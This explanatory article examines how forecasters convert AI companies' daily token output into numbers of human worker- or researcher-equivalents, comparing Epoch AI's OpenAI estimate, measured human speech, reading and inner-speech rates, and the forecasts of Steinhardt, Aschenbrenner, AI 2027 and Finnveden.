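# Converting AI token output into human researcher-equivalents

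## What it takes to turn tokens into a number of workers

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI output that replaces one human researcher working an eight-hour day, including the work of choosing problems and judging results. A worker-equivalent is the same measure for any job, but covers only the tasks that AI can do. Forecasters use both units to express the output of an AI company's computers as a number of people. The output runs to trillions of tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and forecasters have to decide how many of them equal a day of human work.

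*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) gives the economic reason for estimating a number of workers. Economic growth depends on labour, and the human population can't double in a year, but companies have been doubling their stocks of AI chips. If AI could fully substitute for people, the workforce could grow as fast as the stock of chips.

A narrower worry is that a lab could use its computers to run a great many extra researchers on its own research problems at once, and that their results might improve the next generation of AI researchers. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the article, puts the combined staff of the leading labs at roughly 10,000, not all of them researchers, so it would not take many AI researchers to outnumber them. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,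 said the company had reached its goal of an "AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). An intern usually works on problems that someone else has picked, so a researcher-equivalent is a higher standard.

### Tokens and the chips behind them

A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, on average about three quarters of an English word. A model writes one token at a time, and each takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every active parameter, which is an internal number the model uses for that token. A chip can do a limited number of operations a second, so the chips a lab sets aside for running its models cap the number of tokens it can produce in a day. To raise the cap, the lab has to add chips, keep the existing ones busier or run a model that needs less arithmetic per token.

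Input tokens are the ones the model processes, such as a question, a document or a set of instructions. Output tokens are the ones it generates. They include reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working through a problem before it answers or acts. Users often never see these. Thompson (2026), an analyst who tracks the output of AI companies, estimates that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query. Cached tokens are input the model has already processed. The provider stores the earlier computation, so processing them again costs much less.

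Cached input accumulates when a model works as an agent, because it takes many steps with tools such as a code editor and re-reads its own record at each step. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates token use for GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models. Between July and late November 2026, about 75 of every 100 tokens were cached input, 21 were fresh input and 4 were output. The list price of output was five times that of input, and caching cut the effective price of input by two thirds, but input still made up about 62% of the bill.

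Companies often don't make clear which tokens their announced totals cover. In October 2025 Google reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month "processed", which Thompson takes to mean input and output together. Where a company gives only a total, Thompson assumes three input tokens for every output token, a ratio typical of chat, and adds that coding and agent work uses a higher proportion of input. If a forecaster divides a total that includes input by the number of output tokens needed for a day of work, the number of workers comes out four times too high at Thompson's ratio and 25 times too high at GPT-6 Luna's.

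### The formula

Suppose a lab can supply T tokens a day, and its model spends k tokens attempting work that would take a person one hour. A full day of human work then takes 8 × k tokens, and the lab can attempt T / (8 × k) such days of work every day. If a share p of the attempts succeed, the number of worker-equivalents, W, is:

W = T × p / (8 × k)

A small lab might have 8 billion tokens a day and a model that uses 100,000 tokens per human-hour of work. It can attempt 10,000 eight-hour person-days of work each day, and if half the attempts succeed, it has 5,000 worker-equivalents. Halving the success rate, p, has the same effect as doubling the tokens per human-hour, k, because either change doubles the tokens needed for each successful hour of work.

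The formula assumes that a failed attempt wastes only its own tokens, so detecting the failure takes no extra work. It also requires p to be a share of work hours, which can differ greatly from a share of tasks. A model that finishes nine ten-minute tasks and fails one eight-hour task has succeeded on 90% of its tasks but only 16% of the hours of work (1.5 of 9.5).

Methods of counting AI workers differ mainly in how they set k and p. A forecaster who matches AI output to the speed of human thought bases k on the number of words a person thinks in an hour, and in effect sets p to one. A forecaster can instead measure both by running the model on tasks that people have been timed doing.

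Researchers often summarise results on such timed tasks as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI has a 50% success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

### The reference fleet

For T, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in autumn 2025 in two ways, from the company's chips and from its users' messages.

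The chip estimate starts from press reports about OpenAI's spending on computing, from which Epoch AI inferred a total stock of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and an H100-equivalent is the same amount of computing power on any chip. About 480,000 of these (44%) were running models, and the rest were used for training and experiments. Epoch AI assumed that chips running language models reach 5% to 30% of their top speed, which led to an estimate of about 10^25 operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

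The message estimate is based on ChatGPT usage rather than chips. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, which suggests around 4 billion a day by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added 25% for the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, and arrived at 20 trillion. Its final figure mixes the two estimates and has a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

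This figure may be somewhat high as a count of output tokens. The chip estimate assumes that the chips spend all their time generating output, although the GPT-6 Luna bill suggests that processing input can account for more than half of the cost. In the message estimate, 4,000 tokens is 3,000 words, far more than an ordinary chat reply, so the average must include a lot of reasoning or input. Epoch AI also checked its result against the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed, but that figure isn't limited to output. Thompson interprets OpenAI's remarks from the same autumn as implying that about 10 trillion tokens were generated a day.

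Epoch AI's allowance for API tokens is harder to judge. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day, which is about twice that allowance. But if the total includes input tokens, only about 2 trillion may be output. A twofold error in T is tolerable because k is uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

From here on, "reference fleet" means a supply of 19 trillion output tokens a day. This 2025 figure is kept fixed so that different methods can start from the same supply. OpenAI has certainly outgrown it. By the end of March 2026, the company's API alone was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, The Stack reported, two and a half times the October figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year.

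The best late-2026 count comes from Google. According to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), traffic through the APIs for Google's own models rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. The later figure is about 46 trillion tokens a day, which excludes Google's consumer products and probably includes input tokens. By Thompson's tally, Google was already processing about 107 trillion tokens a day across all its products in May 2026.

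W rises in proportion to T, so a headcount can be updated by multiplying it by the growth in T. If OpenAI's output had grown in line with its spending, the 19 trillion tokens would have become 57 trillion after a year, and every worker count based on them would triple. If output had grown as fast as Google's API traffic, it would have reached about 87 trillion. Both estimates are rough, because larger models need more arithmetic per token, better chips and software increase the output from a given budget, and k and p also change with each new model.

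With T fixed at 19 trillion, the formula becomes W = 2.375 trillion × p / k. If k is 500,000 tokens per human-hour, a round number used only for illustration, and every attempt succeeds, the reference fleet amounts to 4.75 million worker-equivalents. Matching the 10,000 or so people at the leading labs would take 40 billion tokens a day, or 0.2% of the fleet's output. If k were a hundred times larger, it would take 21%. A lab could still spare that much, but it would have noticeably less for other work.

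### Copies, speed and the working day

A worker-equivalent is a quantity of finished work, and the number of copies of a model running at once is a poor guide to it. The same model can run at very different speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 output tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. Here is the reference fleet at each speed, again with k at 500,000 and no failures:

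| | Standard speed | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second, each copy | 54 | 750 |
| Copies running at once | 4.1 million | 293,000 |
| Human-hours of work per day, each copy | 9.3 | 130 |
| Worker-equivalents, each copy | 1.2 | 16 |
| Worker-equivalents, whole fleet | 4.75 million | 4.75 million |

The bottom row stays the same because the supply of tokens is held fixed. In practice the supply might change, since the fast service runs on different chips, made by Cerebras. Speed changes how soon a single piece of work is done. A project that would take a person 40 hours needs 20 million tokens at this k. If the steps must be done in sequence, a standard copy needs more than four days of continuous running, and an ultrafast copy needs about seven and a half hours. In much research, each experiment depends on the result of the last, so two fleets with equal headcounts could advance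 a research programme at quite different rates. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate glosses over speed.

Running time is another separate quantity. An agent-workday is eight hours of running by an AI agent, whatever it achieves. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of users inside the company of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents in parallel. That is more than 7.5 agent-workdays per user, but it would equal the same number of worker-equivalents only if an hour of running produced an hour's worth of human work.

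Published counts also assume working days of different lengths. A million workers running around the clock do as much work as three million on eight-hour days. Epoch AI's article uses both units. Its main result, a median of 7 million digital workers, assumes eight-hour days. For comparison, the article also divides OpenAI's 10^25 daily operations by a guess at the speed of the human brain, 10^15 operations a second, and gets around 100,000 workers running day and night. With eight-hour days, the same calculation gives about 350,000 workers, so using the same working day for both results closes some of the gap between them.

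The number of workers also depends on whether it is calculated over a day or a month. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, defines a worker as 160 hours and about 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 2.88 million tokens per eight-hour day. On any given day, the reference fleet could supply 6.6 million such workers. Over a 30-day month it could supply 9.9 million, because a worker's monthly output covers only 20 working days, while the fleet runs all 30.

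The website's total for early 2026 was 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, almost the same as Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone a few months earlier. The match is a coincidence. One of the website's methods divides AI providers' revenue by the monthly cost of a worker, so it measures the labour customers were paying for, whereas Epoch AI estimated what one company's computers could produce.

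## How fast people speak, read and think, as measured

In 01.me's estimate, an AI worker writes 2.88 million tokens in an eight-hour day, or 6,000 tokens (about 4,500 words) a minute. A person speaks about 160 words a minute. Forecasters who match AI output to human thought need a human rate to start from. Researchers have measured several, and these differ widely, mainly because thinking is much harder to time than talking.

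### Speaking, listening and reading

Guidelines for narrating lessons in English recommend 160 words a minute, which Zheng and Meister treat as a comfortable speed for an audience in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). Rayner and Clifton's 2009 review of language research gave a range of 120 to 200 words a minute for ordinary speech and cited experiments in which listeners understood recordings played at twice the normal speed or more. A reasonable upper figure for listening is 400 words a minute, two and a half times the recommended 160, though this figure does not come from measurements over a day's work.

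Reading speed depends on what the reader is trying to do. The usual figure of 300 words a minute comes from Taylor's survey of 12,000 American students, from first grade to college. *Does the mean adequately represent reading performance* recounts that Carver later adopted it as the normal speed of reading for comprehension. Carver found that people read faster when looking for a particular word and slower when trying to memorise ideas. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, give 238 words a minute for non-fiction.

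In *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate*, Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016) investigated why published reading rates range from 100 to 1,500 words a minute. They flashed words one after another, so that readers didn't have to move their eyes along a line. People read nearly 1,200 words a minute when the task isolated the decoding of words, but 800 when there were more words than short-term memory could hold. The highest published rates therefore probably measure word recognition, which is a small part of what a researcher does with a paper.

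### Inner speech and Korba's two counts

Inner speech, the experience of language in one's head without speaking aloud, is the closest thing to thought that psychologists have timed in words. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to say the first thing that came to mind, both aloud and in their heads, and to time themselves. The participants formed whole sentences slightly but significantly faster in their heads than aloud. The researchers attributed the difference to the time it takes to move the lips and tongue.

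Counting gives a similar result. *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* reports three experiments in which people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads. Participants got further silently than aloud in only one of the three. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes implant users who communicated by inner speech at 120 to 150 words a minute, although the device may have partly determined that pace.

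Richard Korba reported a far higher figure in 1990, in a study of people silently solving verbal problems. Curionic's *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute* reprints the abstract. While the subjects worked, Korba recorded the faint electrical activity of their speech muscles. After each problem, they reported the inner speech they had used to solve it, in the clipped form it had taken, and then expanded this into a full statement of their solution. Korba counted the words in both versions and compared them with the time the subjects had taken to solve the problem.

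The full statements corresponded to more than 4,000 words a minute. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who uses the study in a forecast, puts the clipped version at 380 words a minute and the full statements at about 4,200. He dates the study to 2016, but it is from 1990.

The speed of a thought in words per minute depends on which words are counted. In a hypothetical case, someone solves a puzzle in three seconds, recalls 19 words of inner speech, and then takes 210 words to explain the reasoning properly. Counting the recalled words gives 380 words a minute, and counting the explanation gives 4,200. The person didn't go through 210 words in three seconds, so the higher rate measures how much language it takes to explain the thought, and it would double if the explanation were twice as long.

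The muscle recordings offer some check on the clipped count, since Korba found that the count correlated with the amount of muscle activity. But this correlation was stronger when people solved simple problems quickly, and most research problems are neither simple nor quick to solve. The clipped and expanded counts were also highly correlated only when the tasks were easy and the solutions fast.

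Both counts depend on what people remembered and chose to report. In their review *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) note that questionnaires about inner speech can agree only weakly with one another, and that long interviews may alter the experience they are meant to capture. In *The Pace of Inner Speech*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2006) asked whether a sentence that takes ten seconds to say would take ten seconds to think. He guessed that it wouldn't, but added that people may be too quick to assume that such fast thoughts are in inner speech at all.

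The larger difficulty is that Korba timed short bursts of problem-solving, while forecasters apply the result to a whole working day. Eight hours of unbroken thought comes to about 182,000 words at 380 words a minute, and about two million words, or twenty long novels, at 4,200. The experiment gives no evidence that people can keep up either pace all day, or that a researcher who did would get more done.

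### People who report few inner words

To use a words-per-minute rate, we also have to assume that people think in words to roughly the same extent. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, all drawn from 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire about their inner experience. The low group did worse at remembering short lists of words. On the easiest lists, they put 3.7 out of five words in the right place, against 4.2 for the high group. They also had more trouble judging from pictures whether the names of two objects rhymed.

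On the other two tasks, inner speech made no difference. One required people to switch between adding and subtracting, which psychologists had expected to depend on silently telling oneself what to do. In the other, people judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. Nedergaard and Lupyan concluded that inner speech ranges from near constant to nonexistent. The published commentary *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice* accepts the differences in performance as a real contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone completely lacks inner speech.

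Who is right about the extreme case matters little for converting tokens into workers. Dividing a supply of tokens by the inner words of someone who has hardly any gives an enormous number of workers, although that person may do an ordinary day's work. Two people in the low group had a doctorate or a law or medical degree. Even a perfect average of inner speech would be a poor measure of how much people think.

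### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measure human behaviour in bits rather than words. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. They work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key, and express the result in bits per second.

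An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Other activities give similar figures. A record-holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver took in 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7.

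Some entries in Zheng and Meister's table are several times higher: 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and 39 for speech across 17 languages. The figure for speech, at least, depends on how much context researchers take into account. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, given the 128 tokens before it. A fairly rare word such as "protein" is easier to predict at the end of a sentence about eating fish for health. With context included, conversation carried about 13 bits a second, or 4.04 bits per word.

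Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the 10-bit estimate doesn't just reflect slow fingers and tongues, because people also take in information at about 10 bits a second during the early stages of perception. The cube record supports this, because inspecting the cube took nearly as long as solving it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would raise the rate enormously. But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones a forecaster wants to compare.

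Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that the figure of 10 bits per second measures how quickly people make choices that change the outcome of a task. People might also have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behaviour, and Jiang regards its size as an open empirical question. A researcher who thinks for an hour and then writes down one equation has produced very few bits, and the measure doesn't show how much thinking went into them.

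At Bergey and DeDeo's 4.04 bits per word, 10 bits a second is about 149 words, or 198 tokens, a minute. This is close to the speed of speech because Zheng and Meister calculated their figures for typing and listening from word rates, so converting bits back into words partly reverses their calculation. The puzzles and memory contests are more independent evidence. The 4.04 figure also comes from casual talk, much of which is filler. If technical prose carries twice as much information per word, the equivalent rate would be 74 words a minute.

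By the same conversion, at 4.04 bits per word, Korba's expanded count of 4,200 words a minute would be about 280 bits a second, some 28 times Zheng and Meister's estimate. Both results can be right if most of the words in the expanded statements were easy to predict from the clipped ones and so added little information.

### The reference fleet at each rate

The table applies each human rate to the reference fleet. Here k is the rate in tokens per minute times 60, and three words count as four tokens. The table includes two round figures that forecasters assume, 100 tokens a minute and 10 words a second.

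| Human rate | Words a minute | Tokens a minute | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 100 tokens a minute | 75 | 100 | 396 million |
| 10 bits a second, at 4.04 bits per word | 149 | 198 | 200 million |
| Speaking | 160 | 213 | 186 million |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 317 | 125 million |
| Reading, average of US students | 300 | 400 | 99 million |
| Inner speech, clipped | 380 | 500 (rounded) | 79 million |
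| Listening to speeded-up speech | 400 | 533 | 74 million |
| Assumed: 10 words a second | 600 | 800 | 49 million |
| Inner speech, expanded | 4,200 | 5,600 | 7 million |

The slower the assumed human rate, the more people the fleet can match. With the same chips, the same model and no failures, the choice of rate changes the count 56-fold. Most of that spread comes from the expanded count. Without it, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of eight, and the rates for speaking, reading and listening are within a factor of 2.5 of each other.

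The measured speed of thought depends heavily on whether we count the words people recall thinking or the words they would need to explain the thought. There is a fair case for counting the explanatory words, because a model that reasons before answering usually writes its steps out, and Korba's subjects did something similar when they expanded their notes. But the expanded count is the least reliable number in the table, because it depends on how fully a person chooses to explain.

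Every row also assumes that people think or talk for all 480 minutes. If a researcher used clipped inner speech for only a quarter of the day, the average rate would fall to 95 words a minute, and the fleet would match about 317 million people instead of 79 million. AI would look four times more productive only because the researcher spent more of the day looking at graphs or waiting for a program to finish.

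### Whether a word of thought equals a token of output

In condensed inner speech, one word can stand for many thoughts. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's example is "interview", which might refer to an appointment but also carry the worry, the hopes and the need to prepare. In Fernyhough's model, inner speech is condensed by default and expands into something more like dialogue under stress or when a task is hard. If that's right, a researcher's word rate would drop during the hardest parts of the work, and a forecaster would wrongly conclude that those hours took fewer tokens to replace.

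Some thought doesn't use words. Xie and Alanwar reviewed studies of severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and report that people with the condition can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. A language model has less room for wordless thought, since it produces its answers and most of its visible reasoning as tokens. Comparing a model's tokens with a person's inner words therefore counts nearly everything the model writes but leaves out some of the person's thinking, which makes the AI workforce look too large.

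Verbosity also lowers the estimate. Steinhardt observes that language models are wordy, so each of their words conveys less than a human one. If a model needed three words for every word of clipped human thought, the fleet would equal 26 million workers instead of 79 million. Developers could train models to be terser, but Steinhardt doubts that they could become as concise as clipped thought.

Comparing finished text makes a model equivalent to more researchers, because people write far more slowly than they think. The New York Times cites a Finnish analysis in which 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words a minute on average, without having to work out what to write. Code and carefully referenced arguments take much longer. If a researcher's whole output for a day is a 2,000-word report, or about 2,700 tokens, a model running at 54 tokens a second would write that much in 50 seconds.

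If all the reference fleet's output were finished text of that kind, it would match the daily writing of about 7.1 billion such researchers, a thousand times the count from expanded inner speech. The real figure would be much lower because models also use tokens for reasoning and discarded drafts, just as the researcher spent most of the day not typing.

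## Forecasts that divide AI supply by a human rate

Forecasters divided token supplies by a human rate of thought before Epoch AI applied the same method to OpenAI. Three well-known forecasts, made in 2023, 2024 and 2025, predict an AI workforce of between two million and a hundred million. They assume that people think at 500, 100 and 800 tokens a minute respectively. All three count AI workers that run nonstop, each equal to three worker-equivalents.

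### A training budget turned into years of work

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast was about a large language model of 2030. The chips used to train a model can also run it afterwards, so Steinhardt divided the arithmetic needed to train a model by the arithmetic needed to produce one token.

He began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and generating each token takes 3.5 × 10^11, so the same compute could have generated roughly 900 billion tokens. A person thinking 500 tokens a minute without a break would produce 263 million tokens in a year, so 900 billion tokens equal about 3,400 years of thought.

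For 2030, Steinhardt expected a training budget of 10^28 operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, so the compute needed per token grows only with the square root of the training budget. The number of tokens the budget could generate also grows with the square root, here about 180-fold, raising the estimate from 3,400 years to 620,000. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than it should have been for its budget, and correcting for that gives 2.5 million years. Steinhardt then allowed for developers running short of good training text and settled on 1.8 million years. He gave a 50% chance that the true figure would fall between 400,000 and 10 million years, and thought this range was probably too narrow.

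The result is an amount of work, so the equivalent number of workers depends on how fast the lab gets it done. Spread over a year, it equals the work of 1.8 million people working around the clock, or 5.4 million working eight-hour days. Steinhardt expected each copy to run at five times human speed, so 1.8 million copies could finish the work in 2.4 months. During that time, they would match 27 million people working eight-hour days.

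The 1.8 million years equal about 470 trillion tokens, which the reference fleet produces in 25 days. OpenAI passed the 2030 token forecast so early mainly because its models are small. Steinhardt's figures imply a model of about 10 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Models also reached the forecast speed early, since GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed of 54 tokens a second is 6.5 times Steinhardt's human rate. But he was forecasting the output of a much larger model, so the token count alone doesn't show that OpenAI had the workforce he described.

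### Chips and prices turned into workers

The most quoted figure is 100 million AI researchers by about 2027. It appears in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He used token prices to estimate how many tokens a chip could produce.

Aschenbrenner expected fleets of tens of millions of A100-equivalents (the A100 is the Nvidia chip before the H100), each costing about $1 an hour. OpenAI was charging $0.03 per thousand tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens. At that rate, thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match 167 million people. Aschenbrenner rounded this up to 200 million, then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million, or 83 million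 without the rounding.

He described these researchers as working "day and night", so 100 million of them are 300 million worker-equivalents. He called the human rate a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and said the exact numbers mattered little beyond showing that the idea was plausible.

A trillion tokens an hour is 24 trillion a day, a quarter more than the reference fleet's output. Yet OpenAI was running its models on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.5 million A100-equivalents, a twentieth of the chips in Aschenbrenner's calculation. Each unit of computing power was producing about 16 times as many tokens as he had assumed. This is partly because prices fell. Epoch AI uses $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, a third of GPT-4 Turbo's price. Prices also cover more than chip rental, so a method based on them will tend to underestimate the supply.

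Aschenbrenner also considered running fewer researchers at higher speed. A lab can make each copy faster by spreading the model over more chips, but this lowers total output. Steinhardt estimated that cutting total output to a fifth makes each copy 25 times faster. Aschenbrenner applied this estimate to copies that already ran at five times human speed, and concluded that the lab could instead have a million researchers at about 100 times human speed.

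A million researchers at 100 times human speed would do the work of 100 million people, so in this version the lab loses no total output by speeding them up. With the fivefold loss, 100 million human-equivalents should shrink to 20 million, or about 200,000 copies at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner seems to have treated his 100 million human-equivalents as 100 million copies, each already working at five times human speed.

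### Memory turned into copies

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach human level, though their median dates were somewhat later. The size of the AI workforce comes from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which gives the company about 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and assumes that it uses 6% of them to run AI researchers.

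Dean based the estimate on the chips' memory rather than their arithmetic. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of what each copy has done so far. The more copies share a chip, the longer each one waits. Dean imagined a thousand large chips of 2027 running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If the chips held as many copies as their memory allowed, they would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the company instead spread the model thinly to make it fast, they would run only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

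Dean assumed the company would choose something in between, and estimated 300,000 copies, each running at 230 tokens a second, for the first quarter of 2027. He equated 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which makes the human rate 10 words, or 13.3 tokens, a second. A copy running at 230 tokens a second is therefore 17 times as fast as a human, which Dean rounded to 20. At 20 times human speed, the 300,000 copies equal 6 million round-the-clock workers, or 18 million worker-equivalents.

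The supplement contains two estimates for the end of 2027. Its summary has about a million copies running at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million round-the-clock workers. Its detailed projection has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, equivalent to 19 million.

The table converts the three forecasts to eight-hour days, without their authors' rounding, and then applies Steinhardt's human rate to all of them.

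| Forecast | Tokens a day | Assumed human rate, tokens a minute | Worker-equivalents at that rate | Worker-equivalents at 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's 2030 model, work spread over a year | 1.3 trillion | 500 | 5.4 million | 5.4 million |
| Aschenbrenner's 2027 fleet, after setting aside half the chips | 12 trillion | 100 | 250 million | 50 million |
| *AI 2027*, first quarter of 2027 | 6 trillion | 800 | 16 million | 25 million |
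| Reference fleet | 19 trillion | 500 | 79 million | 79 million |

Aschenbrenner forecasts an AI workforce 16 times the size of Dean's, although his supply of tokens is twice as large. The remaining factor of eight comes from their different guesses about how fast people think.

Dean's projections of computing power have held up well so far. He expected the leading company to average a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI that autumn was 1.1 million. He also expected spending on computing to grow about 2.5-fold from 2025 to 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that computing had grown mostly on pace and that OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the $18 billion forecast.

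Overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the speed-up of AI research was one of the measures that lagged. By the summer of 2026, the forecasters had raised that overall figure to between 70% and 90%.

### Dividing by the brain

An older method uses computing power instead of tokens, dividing a lab's total by that of a human brain, assumed to be 10^15 operations a second. For OpenAI, this gives about 100,000 round-the-clock workers. Epoch AI describes that result as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its published median of 7 million is only 70 times larger, or 20 times larger if both figures assume eight-hour days. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of 50 million workers, which is closer to the 80 million Epoch AI gets from thinking speed alone.

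Like the other methods, the brain method implies a number of tokens per hour of human work. The reference fleet uses about 5 × 10^11 operations per token, so a brain's worth of computing produces around 1,900 tokens a second, or 6.8 million an hour. Steinhardt's rate is 30,000 tokens per human-hour and Aschenbrenner's is 6,000.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also shrinks when the divisor is the brain's computing speed instead of the human thought rate. Using thought rate, he converted 30 million A100s into 167 million people. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so the same chips equal no more than 9 million brains, even if they never sit idle and the lab reserves none for experiments.

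One advantage of the brain method is that a lab can't raise its headcount merely by switching to a smaller model. If a new model needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token, the lab can produce ten times as many tokens, and any count based on a thought rate rises tenfold, even if the new model is much worse at research. The brain count stays the same, but it also stays the same when the smaller model is just as good, so it leaves out one of the main ways AI has become cheaper.

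The method also assumes that a model and a brain do the same amount of work per operation, but little evidence supports this. The figure for the brain is a guess, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it is hard to estimate. If the brain performed 10^14 operations a second, the fleet would be equivalent to a million people instead of 100,000.

### Why a token may be worth less than a second of thought

Finnveden (2023) argued more generally against equating AI tokens one for one with human thought in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Like Steinhardt's forecast, the argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it.

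Suppose a model has p parameters and uses c operations per parameter to produce a token. By a standard rule, its developers train it on 20 tokens for every parameter, and each training token costs three times as much as a token the model produces later. Training then takes 3 × 20p × cp operations, or 60cp². If the training lasts N seconds, the same chips can afterwards produce this many tokens a second:

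60cp² / (N × cp) = 60p / N

A model of 100 trillion parameters, trained for a year, could produce 200 million tokens a second on the chips that trained it. A larger model could produce more, because training it would have required so many more chips.

If human-level AI needed only a small training run, its developers' own chips would support fewer copies, but most of the world's chips would be free to run it. Finnveden used this to estimate a minimum token output. He assumed that the world would give such an AI at least a quarter of the computing power that existed in 2023. The largest model that could be trained on that much in a year would have about 11 trillion parameters, and the same chips could run it at 23 million tokens a second. A smaller model would run faster on those chips, and a larger one would need more chips to train, which could then run it.

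If every token were worth a second of a researcher's thought, AI would be doing the work of 23 million researchers thinking at once, which is many times the number of people doing AI research at any given moment. AI must therefore match human researchers earlier, when the average token is still worth much less than a second of thought.

OpenAI has since made the assumed token supply look low. The reference fleet produces 220 million tokens a second, nearly ten times Finnveden's minimum for a quarter of the world's chips. The leading labs employ about 10,000 people, who work a total of about 80,000 hours a day. If the whole fleet did research and only just matched them, it would use about 240 million tokens for each hour of human work. Dividing the fleet's output by Steinhardt's thought rate would give 79 million researchers, about 8,000 times the number of people it matched.

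Finnveden expected AI to make up for weak individual tokens by using many of them. A model might reason at much greater length than a skilled person would need to, split a problem among many copies, or generate many solutions and pick the best. To an outside observer, this might look like one very clever system.

The argument assumes that quantity can replace quality, as Finnveden pointed out in a note. If no number of weak thoughts adds up to a good research idea, people will keep doing most of the research until a model is good enough, and AI will then overtake them by a huge margin. At that point a one-for-one exchange rate might be roughly right. Finnveden also thought it plausible that AI would take over research one task at a time, in which case a single exchange rate for all research wouldn't mean much.

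A later reviewer of the essay objected that "lots of mediocre thinking" might be the wrong description, because models had become better at hard problems by reasoning for longer. Finnveden replied that his meaning included many ordinary steps adding up to a good answer. The disagreement hardly matters for counting workers, since on either view the model uses many tokens to replace a short stretch of expert thought.

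The exchange rate can also err in the other direction. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. This is partly why Epoch AI combined its one-for-one count of 80 million with data on how many tokens the model uses for software tasks.

### Research effort and research progress

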